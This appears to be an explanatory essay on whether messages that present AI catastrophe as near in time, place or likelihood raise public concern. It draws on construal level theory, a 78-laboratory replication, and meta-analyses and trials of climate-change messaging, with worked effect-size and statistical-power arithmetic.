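# Whether presenting AI catastrophe as near in time, place and person raises concern

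## What it means for a risk to feel near

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself in the here and now. A danger can seem far off because it lies decades ahead, because it threatens another country or other people, or because it may never come at all. Climate campaigners have tried to shorten that distance with messages about local floods and present-day storms, and researchers have tested whether these messages work. The campaigners assume that the public will worry more, and back action, if the danger feels close. The same assumption is now common among people who warn about AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control as a result of advanced AI.

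### Why campaigners expect nearness to work

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people engage poorly with the risk of extinction through AI because it has no precedent and they cannot relate it to anything in their own lives. People also judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and there are none of extinction through AI. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about things close at hand, such as jobs and children. They expect worry about these to make AI a higher public priority and create "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce the catastrophic risks.

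The approach appeals partly because earlier efforts were frustrating. AI safety donors spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Yet the public still ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and Scala work at the foundation, a group of former marketers, so its ranking isn't independent support for their argument. But in three experiments with 10,800 participants, whose abstract appeared in Neuroscience News, people were also much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones.

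ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*, a campaign group's guide for supporters, already recommends starting with what AI can do today, moving on to near-term worries and only then raising longer-term risks. Other warnings present the catastrophe itself as near in time. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon was giving a view about timing and may not have been thinking about persuasion technique, but his sentence still works as a proximity message, one worded to make a risk seem nearer (climate researchers call this "proximizing").

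ControlAI's opening messages, such as those about job loss, replace a far risk with a near one, while Coxon's warning of extinction by 2030 keeps the focus on extinction but presents it as near. Evidence for one strategy is therefore weak evidence for the other. The polls show that people worry more about job loss than about extinction, but the two risks also differ in familiarity, severity and how likely people think they are. So the polls don't show whether extinction would worry people more if it felt as near as losing a job.

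### Four kinds of distance

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman describe psychological distance as distance from the self in the here and now. They name four dimensions: time, space, social distance and "hypotheticality", which is how unlikely or imaginary something seems. Their theory also holds that distance makes people think more abstractly. A writer can make the risk in the sentence "An AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people" seem nearer or farther on each dimension.

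| Dimension | Near version | Far version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | By 2030, an AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people. | By 2100, an AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people. |
| Place | An AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people in your city. | An AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people on another continent. |
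| Social closeness | An AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people, your family among them. | An AI system could escape human control and kill large numbers of people whom you will never meet. |
| Likelihood | An AI system will probably escape human control and kill large numbers of people. | There is a remote chance that an AI system will escape human control and kill large numbers of people. |

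Human extinction would kill people in every city and every family, so a message that described it as happening far away or only to strangers would be false. A writer can spell that out, but can't make extinction any closer in place or social distance than it already is. A message can still vary how soon and how likely extinction seems.

*From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, a paper on how distance affects people's defence of the social system they live in, describes the dimensions as influencing one another and producing a single overall sense of distance. For example, a reader who sees "by 2030" instead of "by 2100" may think the event is more probable as well as sooner, or may find so early a date absurd and think the event less probable.

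Climate change and AI catastrophe differ in likelihood. Most of the climate messages in these experiments describe something that is already happening, whereas AI catastrophe has not happened and experts disagree about whether it will. The research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers about this in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only one in ten of the people invited replied. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Some experts reject such questions altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which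 covers an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that they presuppose an existential threat.

Applying the climate research to AI involves an extra difficulty. A climate campaigner writing about a flood in Houston can show photographs of it, but someone writing about AI killing people there has to persuade readers that this could happen at all before the location can make the risk feel near.

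### The chain from wording to action

The assumption is really several claims joined end to end:

wording → felt distance → concern → policy support → action

The wording of a message is supposed to change felt distance, which is how near or far a person says the risk is. Felt distance should then change concern, meaning reported worry. Concern should raise policy support, such as approval of a limit on AI development, and that support should lead some people to act by writing to a representative, giving money or voting on the issue.

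A message can make an issue feel closer without changing people's attitudes towards it. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that people use to write a story with an AI system about their own life after a policy failure. Stories about a 14-month wait for a specialist appointment, following cuts to medical training grants, made science funding feel a good deal closer as an issue but hardly changed support for it. The same tool did shift attitudes on protecting satellites from cyberattack, so making an issue feel closer can sometimes change attitudes, but not reliably.

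The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different dates for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI able to replace human workers in most occupations. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

Even when every link holds, the effect shrinks along the way. Suppose a message makes a risk feel nearer by 0.4 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Suppose also that each standard deviation of felt nearness raises concern by half a standard deviation, and that concern raises policy support at the same rate. These numbers are invented but generous, and policy support still rises by only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.10 of a standard deviation. Action is one link further along. A message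 can also raise concern in other ways, such as by giving new facts or frightening people, so a rise in concern alone doesn't show that nearness was the cause.

### How an experiment tests a link

The main tool is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in politics, age and prior worry, so a difference in their later answers comes from either the message or chance.

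*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (Zhang, Xu and McCauley, 2025) describes a typical experiment, run in Texas. All participants read a passage about climate change making extreme weather more frequent and severe, which drew on a report by the UN's climate panel. One group also read about Hurricane Imelda, which hit Texas in 2019, and another read about Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa the same year. The control group read only the general passage. Everyone then answered questions about risk perception, policy support and willingness to change their behaviour.

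Participants also rated eight statements about how far away the effects of climate change were, in place and in social terms. These ratings served as a manipulation check, which tests whether a message changed what it was meant to change. The three groups reported about the same felt distance, so the messages hadn't changed how near climate change felt. The flat results on concern and policy support therefore don't show that nearness doesn't matter, because the study never tested the effect of feeling nearer. Zhang and colleagues raise one possible reason the messages failed, which is that many Americans have already been through disasters close to home and may already have felt that climate change was near.

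In the same data, people who felt climate change to be nearer were also more concerned and more supportive of climate policy. That correlation doesn't show that messages presenting climate change as near would work, because worry may itself make a risk feel near, and political views may drive both. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers on the Pacific Crest Trail after wildfires, repeats other researchers' warning that a link between felt distance and behaviour doesn't guarantee that a message designed to reduce distance will change what people do.

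Excluding people after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable. Zhang and colleagues excluded 305 of the 777 Texans who finished the survey for failing attention checks, one of which asked them to summarise what they had just read. If some messages were harder to summarise than others, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the message they read.

### Silence or a distant version

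The question an experiment answers depends on what the control group reads. Suppose one group reads that AI could kill large numbers of people by 2030 and the control group reads nothing. A difference in concern shows the effect of the whole message compared with no message, which is what a campaigner deciding whether to run an advertisement needs to know. It doesn't show that the near date raised concern, because the same message without a date might have worried people as much.

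A study can test nearness in time by giving one group a sentence that puts an AI catastrophe at an early date and a comparison group the same sentence with the date changed to 2100. Only the date differs, so any difference in concern between the groups comes from the date. But without a group that reads neither sentence, the study can't show whether either one raises concern above what people would feel anyway. The early date may have raised concern, or the late one may have lowered it by reassuring readers who expect to be dead by then.

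An experiment with both kinds of comparison group can separate these cases. Menon and Baobao Zhang's experiment had a control group and three dates (2026, 2030 and 2060), according to the abstract that UC Merced (2025) published. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared their personalised stories with a ready-made story on the same issue and with writing on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The gain in closeness was more than twice as large against the unrelated writing as against the ready-made story, so an effect size is incomplete without its comparison group.

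### How large an effect is, and how small an effect a study can see

Researchers use different scales, so they convert results into an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If respondents rate their concern from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, an effect of d = 0.10 is 0.10 × 1.5, or 0.15 of a point, for example an average of 4.15 instead of 4.00. The average would rise by the same amount if 15 people in every 100 moved up by one point and nobody else moved.

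Any such figure is an estimate from a sample, so researchers report a confidence interval with it. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time over many repeated studies. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated a gain in support for science funding of 0.10 standard deviations over unrelated writing, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.24. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But it also includes 0.20, which would be a respectable effect for a few minutes of writing, so the study leaves open whether there was an effect.

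How small an effect a study can detect depends mostly on how many people took part. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of d (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly the square root of 2/n. To count as significant at the 5% level, an estimate must lie about 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80% of studies to clear that bar (researchers call this 80% power) the true effect must sit a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Adding the two gives the rule:

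smallest effect that a study will usually detect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

This comes to 0.16, or roughly a quarter of a point on the 7-point scale, with 600 people per group, which is about what Menon and Baobao Zhang had if they split their 2,440 respondents evenly. The science funding experiment had about 330 people per group and could usually detect 0.22. The Texas experiment had 472 people in three groups and its limit was nearer 0.32, so its null result is stronger evidence against a large shift in felt distance than against a small one.

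These limits are high compared with the effect of 0.10 from the invented chain above. With 600 people per group, a real effect of that size would reach significance only about four times in ten. The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many people, and detecting 0.10 reliably takes nearly 1,600 in each group.

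## Whether distance makes people think abstractly

Researchers who study proximity messages often start from Trope and Liberman's construal level theory. According to the theory, people think about distant things in terms of purpose and essentials, and about near things in terms of means and detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

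The theory seemed to explain why so many people do little about climate change. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning in *Climate Change From a Distance*: people who see climate change as distant will think about it vaguely and so struggle to see what anyone could do about it. A message that makes the problem seem closer should therefore make it more concrete and easier to act on. The same argument could apply to AI catastrophe, but only if distance changes how abstractly people think. The largest experiment on this question found that distance has little effect on abstract thinking.

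### The direct claim and the downstream claim

Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, describe an abstract thought as a few features that convey the "perceived essence" of an event, and a concrete one as made up of more incidental details. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, explain why distance might prompt abstraction. A request to "play a CD" only works among people who own CDs, whereas "play some music" makes sense in almost any time or place. Abstract ideas still apply when the setting changes, so they should be more useful for thinking about settings unlike one's own.

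According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are more distant. Trope and Liberman add in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* that all four kinds of distance work in a similar way, and that thinking abstractly also makes things seem more distant. Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2007) reported four studies of this reverse effect in *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*. People who thought about why they would do something, rather than how, were more inclined to see the distant future as the right time to do it.

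A further claim is that thinking abstractly then changes people's judgement and behaviour. In one experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, people rated how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to happen, people became more willing to join if its content was desirable and less willing if its main attraction was that it was easy to join. The proposed explanation is that an unlikely event seems distant, so people think about it abstractly and give more weight to the goal than to the practicalities.

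For a proximity message to work as the theory describes, a near date would have to make people think more concretely about a catastrophe, and concrete thinking would have to make them more concerned. The second step was doubtful even in theory. Wang and colleagues point out that concrete thinking may make consequences feel tangible, but that abstract thinking may help people act on their long-term goals.

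### Keys, locks and secure houses

The usual measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday activities with two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", people choose between "putting a key in the lock", which describes the means, and "securing the house", which describes the purpose. The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person chooses.

In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 of these activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). In 2006, Fujita and colleagues tested physical distance by asking 68 students in New York to imagine living in a new apartment either just outside the city or just outside Los Angeles. Those who imagined the apartment near Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

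Both effects are larger than the social psychology average of about 0.43. But the experiments had so few participants that either true effect could be very small or very large. Calderon and colleagues calculate 95% intervals of 0.18 to 1.66 for the time experiment and 0.06 to 1.03 for the place experiment.

### A large literature of small studies

Hundreds of experiments followed. Soderberg and colleagues combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of many studies' results. The 125 studies of the direct claim had an average effect of 0.475 in Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. They also reported a medium-sized average effect for the downstream claim.

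An average of published studies can be too high if journals mostly print successes, a problem called publication bias. Small studies give erratic results, but their estimates should scatter evenly around the average if none are missing. Soderberg and colleagues found too few on the low side, and adding 39 imaginary studies to even out the scatter reduced the average to 0.30. They kept the higher figure as their best estimate because the uneven scatter could reflect real differences between studies, and because unreliable measures would have lowered the average, which should cancel some of the bias.

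They were also reassured that independent laboratories reported effects as large as those from researchers trained by Trope or Liberman, and that effects had not shrunk over the years. Neither finding is very reassuring, because a preference for significant results would inflate the published effects of every laboratory in every year.

The samples are small enough that the inflation could be serious. The median experiment on the direct claim had 70 participants, by Calderon and colleagues' count. With 35 people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about 0.24, so an estimate has to reach roughly 0.47 to be significant. If journals published only significant results in the theory's favour, every published estimate from a study of that size would be at least roughly 0.47, even if distance had no effect. An average of 0.475 is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is close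 to that large.

In a 2024 preprint (a paper released before peer review), Maier and colleagues reanalysed the meta-analysis data with newer methods that correct for publication bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected direct effect was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies of this size should produce. If each study has a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect, for example, about a third of the studies should find one.

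Others have reached similar conclusions. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post on the statistics of this literature, argues that researchers would need a significance threshold of 0.001, instead of the usual 0.05, to keep the risk of false positives low. It finds "no credible evidence" for the theory even in the results that pass this stricter test. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a more direct check, in which researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples 2.5 times as large, or 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10 (a d of about 0.2).

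### The test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest test of whether distance makes people think abstractly. Their 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people between July 2023 and October 2024. The study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data, and a disappointing result could not go unpublished.

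Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance, and received either the near or far version. The time and place experiments closely followed the originals from 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable original for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same design. In the social experiment, for example, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and doesn't. A positive effect in the table means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

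| Dimension | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing 19 activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | Doing 13 activities in a new home near one's own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social closeness | A similar or a dissimilar person doing 25 activities | none | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
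| Likelihood | Doing nine activities to help a friend who has a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | none | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Only the effect of time was significant in the predicted direction, and it was less than a tenth as large as in the original study. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow, a difference of about one description for every three people. When the team left out people who had misremembered the instructions, the confidence interval just included zero. The effect was significant in the predicted direction for five of the 19 activities and in the opposite direction for another five.

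Unlike the hurricane messages in the Texas experiment, the wording in these experiments changed how distant things felt, so weak wording doesn't explain the small effects on abstract thinking. Each participant also rated how near or far the wording from one of the other three experiments felt. The far versions felt much farther, with differences from 0.98 standard deviations for time to 1.98 for likelihood. Laboratories where the far version felt especially far didn't find larger effects.

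A flaw in the form produced the social result, in which participants chose abstract descriptions less often for the person unlike them, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A reviewer of the plan had noticed that the abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer than the concrete ones, so the team asked several hundred other people to rate them. When these raters compared the two descriptions of each activity, they rated the abstract one 0.75 standard deviations more positive. Participants were choosing the more flattering descriptions for someone like themselves, and those were usually the abstract ones.

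To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect of distance on an item whose two descriptions sounded equally pleasant. The social effect was then close to zero (d = 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07). The effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12, and the other two did not change. The corrected results therefore show no reversal, and the largest effect in the theory's favor is about an eighth of a standard deviation.

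### What defenders of the theory can say

The participants had an average age of 21.6, nearly 70% were women, and 52 laboratories gave them course credit, so most were probably students. No laboratory in Africa or South America took part. This limits what campaigners can learn from the study about voters in general. It is a weaker defence of the theory, because the original experiments also used students and Trope and Liberman describe a basic feature of human thought. The effects also varied no more between laboratories than would be expected by chance.

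Reliance on a single measure is a bigger weakness. The form covers the difference between why and how, but in the theory, abstraction also means thinking in broad categories, or about causes rather than effects. Calderon and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nguyen and colleagues, which suggests that a modified version of the form may show larger and more reliable effects of time. But the standard form can detect abstraction. When researchers told people to think more abstractly or more concretely, scores moved by 1.42 standard deviations. The team had tested four other measures the same way on a computer, and none worked as intended.

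Another defence is that the average hides opposite effects in different people. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Distance-construal relationship*, reported four experiments in which distance made people feel less in control of a situation, which made them think more abstractly. The pattern reversed among people who generally believe that outside forces control their lives. The two effects could therefore cancel out in a large sample, and similar results across laboratories would not rule this out, since each laboratory's sample would include both groups. But accepting this defence means giving up the general rule that distance makes people think more abstractly. It would also be little use to a campaigner, who would need to know each reader's beliefs about control to predict which way a message would push them.

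The gap between tomorrow and next year is also small compared with the decades at issue in warnings about climate or AI. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer gaps, but analysed only gaps of up to a year. A defender of the theory could reasonably ask for a test that compares 2030 with 2100. The 78 laboratories also asked about chores and errands, and people may think differently about a threat to their lives.

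None of this makes the old estimates credible again. When choosing experiments to repeat, Calderon and colleagues skipped any that others had already failed to replicate and any whose original results did not fit the theory, so the selection if anything favoured the theory. They also mention a large 2021 experiment on distance in time by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, which found an effect in the expected direction but a much smaller one than earlier studies had. Ledgerwood also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis.

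### Abstraction and the distance of climate change

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a real threat, climate change. They surveyed 217 Australians in 2014 and another 216 in 2016. Both samples roughly matched the population. Respondents rated statements such as "Climate change will not change my life, or my family's lives anytime soon", which gave a score for how distant climate change felt to them. They also completed two measures of abstract thinking, the Behavior Identification Form and a task in which they guessed the upper and lower limits of quantities such as the water used in a shower. A wide range counted as abstract thinking. The two measures did not correlate with each other in either survey, so at least one of them probably measures something other than abstract thinking.

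In the first survey, felt distance did not correlate with abstraction on either measure. Wang and colleagues wrote new items about environmental behaviour for the second survey, and people who felt climate change to be *nearer* gave more abstract answers (r = −0.32). This is a moderate correlation in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, although the paper's abstract describes distance and abstraction as unrelated in all three studies.

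The new items may partly explain this result. For "carpooling", the concrete answer was "sharing transportation with others" and the abstract one was "reducing the number of cars on the road". Anyone worried about the climate would be drawn to the second answer whether or not they were thinking abstractly. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the general items, about things like greeting someone, showed a weaker correlation in the same direction (r = −0.22).

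The third study was an experiment with 319 students in Perth. Most of them watched a video of rainfall declining over Western Australia across 70 years. Wang and colleagues varied the dates so that the severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085, which makes this one of the few tests with gaps of decades. The viewers then wrote either about how rainfall was changing, to encourage concrete thinking, or about why, to encourage abstract thinking. A control group skipped both tasks.

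Neither the dates nor the writing changed felt distance or scores on the form. Participants also received $10 in coins and could give some to an environmental charity. They gave about $6 on average, with no significant difference between the versions. These null results are weak evidence about the theory. With about 90 people for each date, the study could usually detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Every version of the message also began with "Climate change is happening now", which may have masked any effect of the date. Because felt distance didn't change, the experiment could not test whether it affects abstraction or giving.

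### Other ways a near risk could raise concern

Suppose the corrected effect of time, 0.12, holds for threats as well as chores, and each standard deviation of concreteness raises concern by half a standard deviation, which is a generous assumption. By making people think more concretely, a nearer date would then raise concern by 0.06 of a standard deviation, or less than a tenth of a point on a 7-point scale. A survey experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that effect reliably.

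Calderon and colleagues ask how such small direct effects could produce the medium-sized downstream effects in the published literature. Publication bias may have inflated the downstream effects too, or distance may affect judgement without changing how abstractly people think. In the second case, proximity messages could still work, but for reasons that have little to do with this theory.

Emotion is one possible explanation. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction*, a pair of meta-analyses, treats distance and abstraction as separate influences on how strongly people feel, and proposes that their effects differ by type of emotion. A nearby danger could frighten someone without changing how abstractly they think about it. Personal relevance is another possible explanation, and a simple one. People pay attention to a flood in their own street because it threatens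 their house, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of abstraction.

Perceived likelihood may matter most for AI, since people disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen. In the Australian surveys, felt distance correlated strongly with scepticism about climate change (0.79 and 0.74). Part of this correlation would arise because some of the distance statements were about whether climate change was real. But in the first survey, answers about place and time also correlated strongly with answers to those statements (0.83 and 0.87), so many people who call a risk far away may mainly mean that they don't believe in it. In that case, a message that gives an early date for an AI catastrophe would raise concern only if it also made the catastrophe more believable.

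These routes are plausible, but each is a hypothesis about particular messages and needs its own test. Construal level theory once offered a general reason to expect proximity messages to work across subjects, including ones nobody had studied. It no longer gives campaigners much reason to expect that.

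## What reviews and meta-analyses of climate messages found

Without a general theory, campaigners have to rely on tests of proximity messages, most of which were about climate change. Pollsters have asked since at least 1997 whether climate change has already begun, and psychologists have run dozens of experiments on making it seem closer. Researchers have not studied views of AI catastrophe on that scale.

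Researchers have summarised the climate studies in reviews, which describe the results and sometimes count how many studies succeeded, and in meta-analyses, which average the effects across studies. A count doesn't show how large the effects are, and an average can combine messages that have little in common. Researchers have also run multi-message trials, which collect new data by randomly assigning people to one of many messages or to a shared control group. These trials test only the version of each message that the organisers wrote.

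### Surveys and experiments up to 2019

Maiella, La Malva and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, searched five databases for work published up to November 2019 and kept 19 of the 253 articles they found. They concluded that people are generally more willing to act when climate change seems near and concrete, though several studies found otherwise. Ten of the articles were about mitigation (limiting climate change, for example by using less energy), two were about adaptation (preparing for its effects), and seven covered both.

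This grouping combines surveys and experiments, and much of the support for nearness comes from the surveys. Spence and colleagues surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as nearer were more concerned and more prepared to cut their energy use. Milfont and colleagues surveyed 5,815 New Zealanders and found that people living closer to the coast were more likely to believe in climate change and to support regulating emissions. But people on the coast may differ from people inland in many other ways. Chen's survey of 245 people in Taiwan found no significant link between how distant climate change felt to people and their intention to act.

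The surveys also suggest that worries about local and distant effects are linked to different kinds of action. Haden and colleagues surveyed 162 Californian farmers. Those who worried about local water supplies were more inclined to adopt new irrigation practices, a form of adaptation, while concern about the global climate was linked to mitigation, such as using energy and nitrogen more efficiently. In Britain and Switzerland, Brügger and colleagues found that the risk people saw to distant places predicted their support for climate policy better than the risk they saw close to home.

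The most likely reason for the farmers' answers is that new irrigation protects a farmer's own crop, while a cut in emissions helps everyone a little. A limit on AI development is more like the cut in emissions, so evidence that local worries lead people to protect their own property is little help in predicting whether such worries would lead them to support a limit.

About half of the 19 articles report experiments, and their results are less encouraging than those of the surveys. The clearest success was an experiment on mitigation, in which Jones and colleagues showed 333 Australians a multimedia message that presented climate change as either near or far. People who saw the near version were more concerned and had stronger intentions to act. The effect seemed to come from making climate change feel more certain and more likely to affect people like them. The message didn't significantly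 change how far off in time climate change felt.

Other mitigation experiments had different results. Soliman and colleagues tested 147 Canadians and found that making future effects feel close in time increased intentions and reported behaviour only when combined with a message about what other people do. In a Dutch field experiment with 197 students, Griffioen and colleagues found larger electricity savings in the group whose task encouraged more social distance.

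Some experiments asked about both mitigation and adaptation. Schuldt and colleagues got Americans to judge the Maldives as closer, but this didn't increase their support for climate policy. Rickard and colleagues gave 376 people in New York State and Singapore messages that varied in date and place, and found few effects. Liberals in New York were most supportive of policy when the message was set in New York in 2066, near in place but far in time. Maiella and colleagues reviewed two articles on adaptation alone, but both relied on surveys, so no experiment in the review tested adaptation separately.

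### How near climate change already seemed

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) later questioned the premise of these campaigns in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*. They reviewed opinion polls and studies of climate action and concluded that most people already saw climate change as happening now and close by.

*Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that 12 of 27 polls examined showed a consistent majority who thought climate change was already happening, or would be within a few years, in their own country and local area. Such views predate recent disasters. Grist, a climate news site, reported that 48% of Americans in a 1997 Gallup poll thought global warming had already begun. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% said climate change would threaten their own country within 20 years.

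Poll answers depend a good deal on the question. In one poll that Reynolds describes, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives. But in a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. People can believe the climate is changing in their own country without feeling that it has affected them much. The polls are therefore better evidence that most people don't place climate change in the far future than that they feel it is close to their own lives.

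Campaigners may have taken the opposite view partly because researchers misread an early paper, a British survey by Spence and colleagues that has more than 1,300 citations. More than half of the respondents expected to see the effects of climate change where they lived, but van Valkengoed told Grist that people often cite the survey as evidence that the public finds climate change distant. The idea then spread into practical guides, and only 6% of those that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that the evidence for doing so was weak.

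The review also found mixed evidence on whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it. Some studies found that they do, others found no relationship, and a few found that they do more. For example, Reynolds reports that people who expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves strongly supported climate policy, especially if they thought developing countries would suffer.

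Van Valkengoed and colleagues looked at 30 studies of attempts to reduce distance. The outcomes included support for environmental policies, donations and changes such as driving less. According to Grist, more than 80% of the studies found no evidence that the approach worked, which leaves at most five that did find evidence. That is a poor record for such popular advice, though a count of studies can't show that the average effect is zero.

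### The ceiling argument

If most people already think climate change is close, messages can do little to make it seem closer, which could explain why so many experiments failed. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell asks why campaigners should spend money telling people something they already know. He would rather persuade them that they can act and that their actions will make a difference. He also worries that repeating the claim that everyone sees climate change as distant could discourage people from acting, because they would think nobody else cared.

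If the argument is right, proximity messages should do more for people who still see the risk as far away. That makes the climate results a doubtful guide to AI, since someone who has never thought about extinction through AI, or who expects it in several centuries if at all, could still come to see it as much closer. An early date might shift that person's view much more than another flood photograph would shift the view of someone already worried about the climate.

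However, the fact that people's views have room to shift doesn't show that a message would shift them. The mixed survey results also raise a problem unrelated to a ceiling effect. If people who see a risk as distant are about as willing to act as everyone else, making it feel near may do very little to make them more willing to act.

### The average climate message

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 396 effect sizes from 76 independent American experiments with 76,033 participants. It includes only experiments that randomly assigned participants, measured attitudes to climate change and had a control group that received no climate message. It excludes measures of behaviour and intentions.

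The average over all 396 effects was 0.03 in Hedges' g, which wasn't statistically significant. But some experiments tested misinformation or sceptical arguments, meant to reduce belief in climate change. Rode and colleagues removed these, along with messages that mixed both sides. The remaining 312 effects, from 69 samples, averaged 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.10.

An effect of 0.08 is about an eighth of a point on a 7-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.5. A single experiment would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to detect it reliably. Sceptical messages had a much larger average effect of −0.29, which suggests that doubt is easier to create than belief. Tests showed little sign of publication bias, unlike those in the literature on distance and abstraction.

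The size of the effect depended on which attitude the researchers measured. The average was 0.12 for belief that climate change is happening, 0.11 for perceived risk and 0.08 for concern. For policy support it was only 0.01, significantly lower than for the other attitudes. Rode and colleagues suggest that policy support moved less because policies cost money, people need to see how a policy would solve the problem, and many of the messages were designed to change beliefs. This result is discouraging for campaigners who want limits on AI. But it is an average over all kinds of message, including statements about scientific consensus and appeals to religion, so it can't show whether proximity messages in particular fail to raise policy support.

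Messages that presented climate change as near had an average effect of 0.13 (18 effect sizes from six samples), while those that presented it as far away had an average effect of 0.04 (16 effect sizes from five samples). Rode and colleagues list near messages among the most promising types, but both averages rest on so few independent samples that the usual significance test is unreliable, and in the paper's notes they advise readers to ignore results of this kind. Overall, the type of message made no statistically significant difference.

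These few samples may be the closest thing to a pooled estimate for proximity messages. There seems to be no meta-analysis of such messages alone, at least in PubMed from 2024 onwards. Rode and colleagues ended their search in early 2020, so they also missed the largest test.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed the messages based on earlier research. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The fieldwork took place between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, a paper describing the data.

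A trial like this makes it easier to compare messages. If one team tests a local message on students and another tests an emotional message on retired people, any difference in the results could come from the audience or the questions rather than the messages. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports another tournament of this kind, gives this as the main reason for testing many messages together.

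The distance message presented climate change as an immediate, local threat and asked participants to think about how it affected them personally. Another asked them to write a letter to a child or other family member in a future generation, describing what they had done to protect the planet and how they wanted to be remembered. Under the statistical model, each range in the table has a 94% probability of containing the true effect.

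| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over the control group | Result for the distance message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Distance message | 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) | Best of the 11 |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Letter to a future generation | 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) | Smaller gain than the letter, if any |
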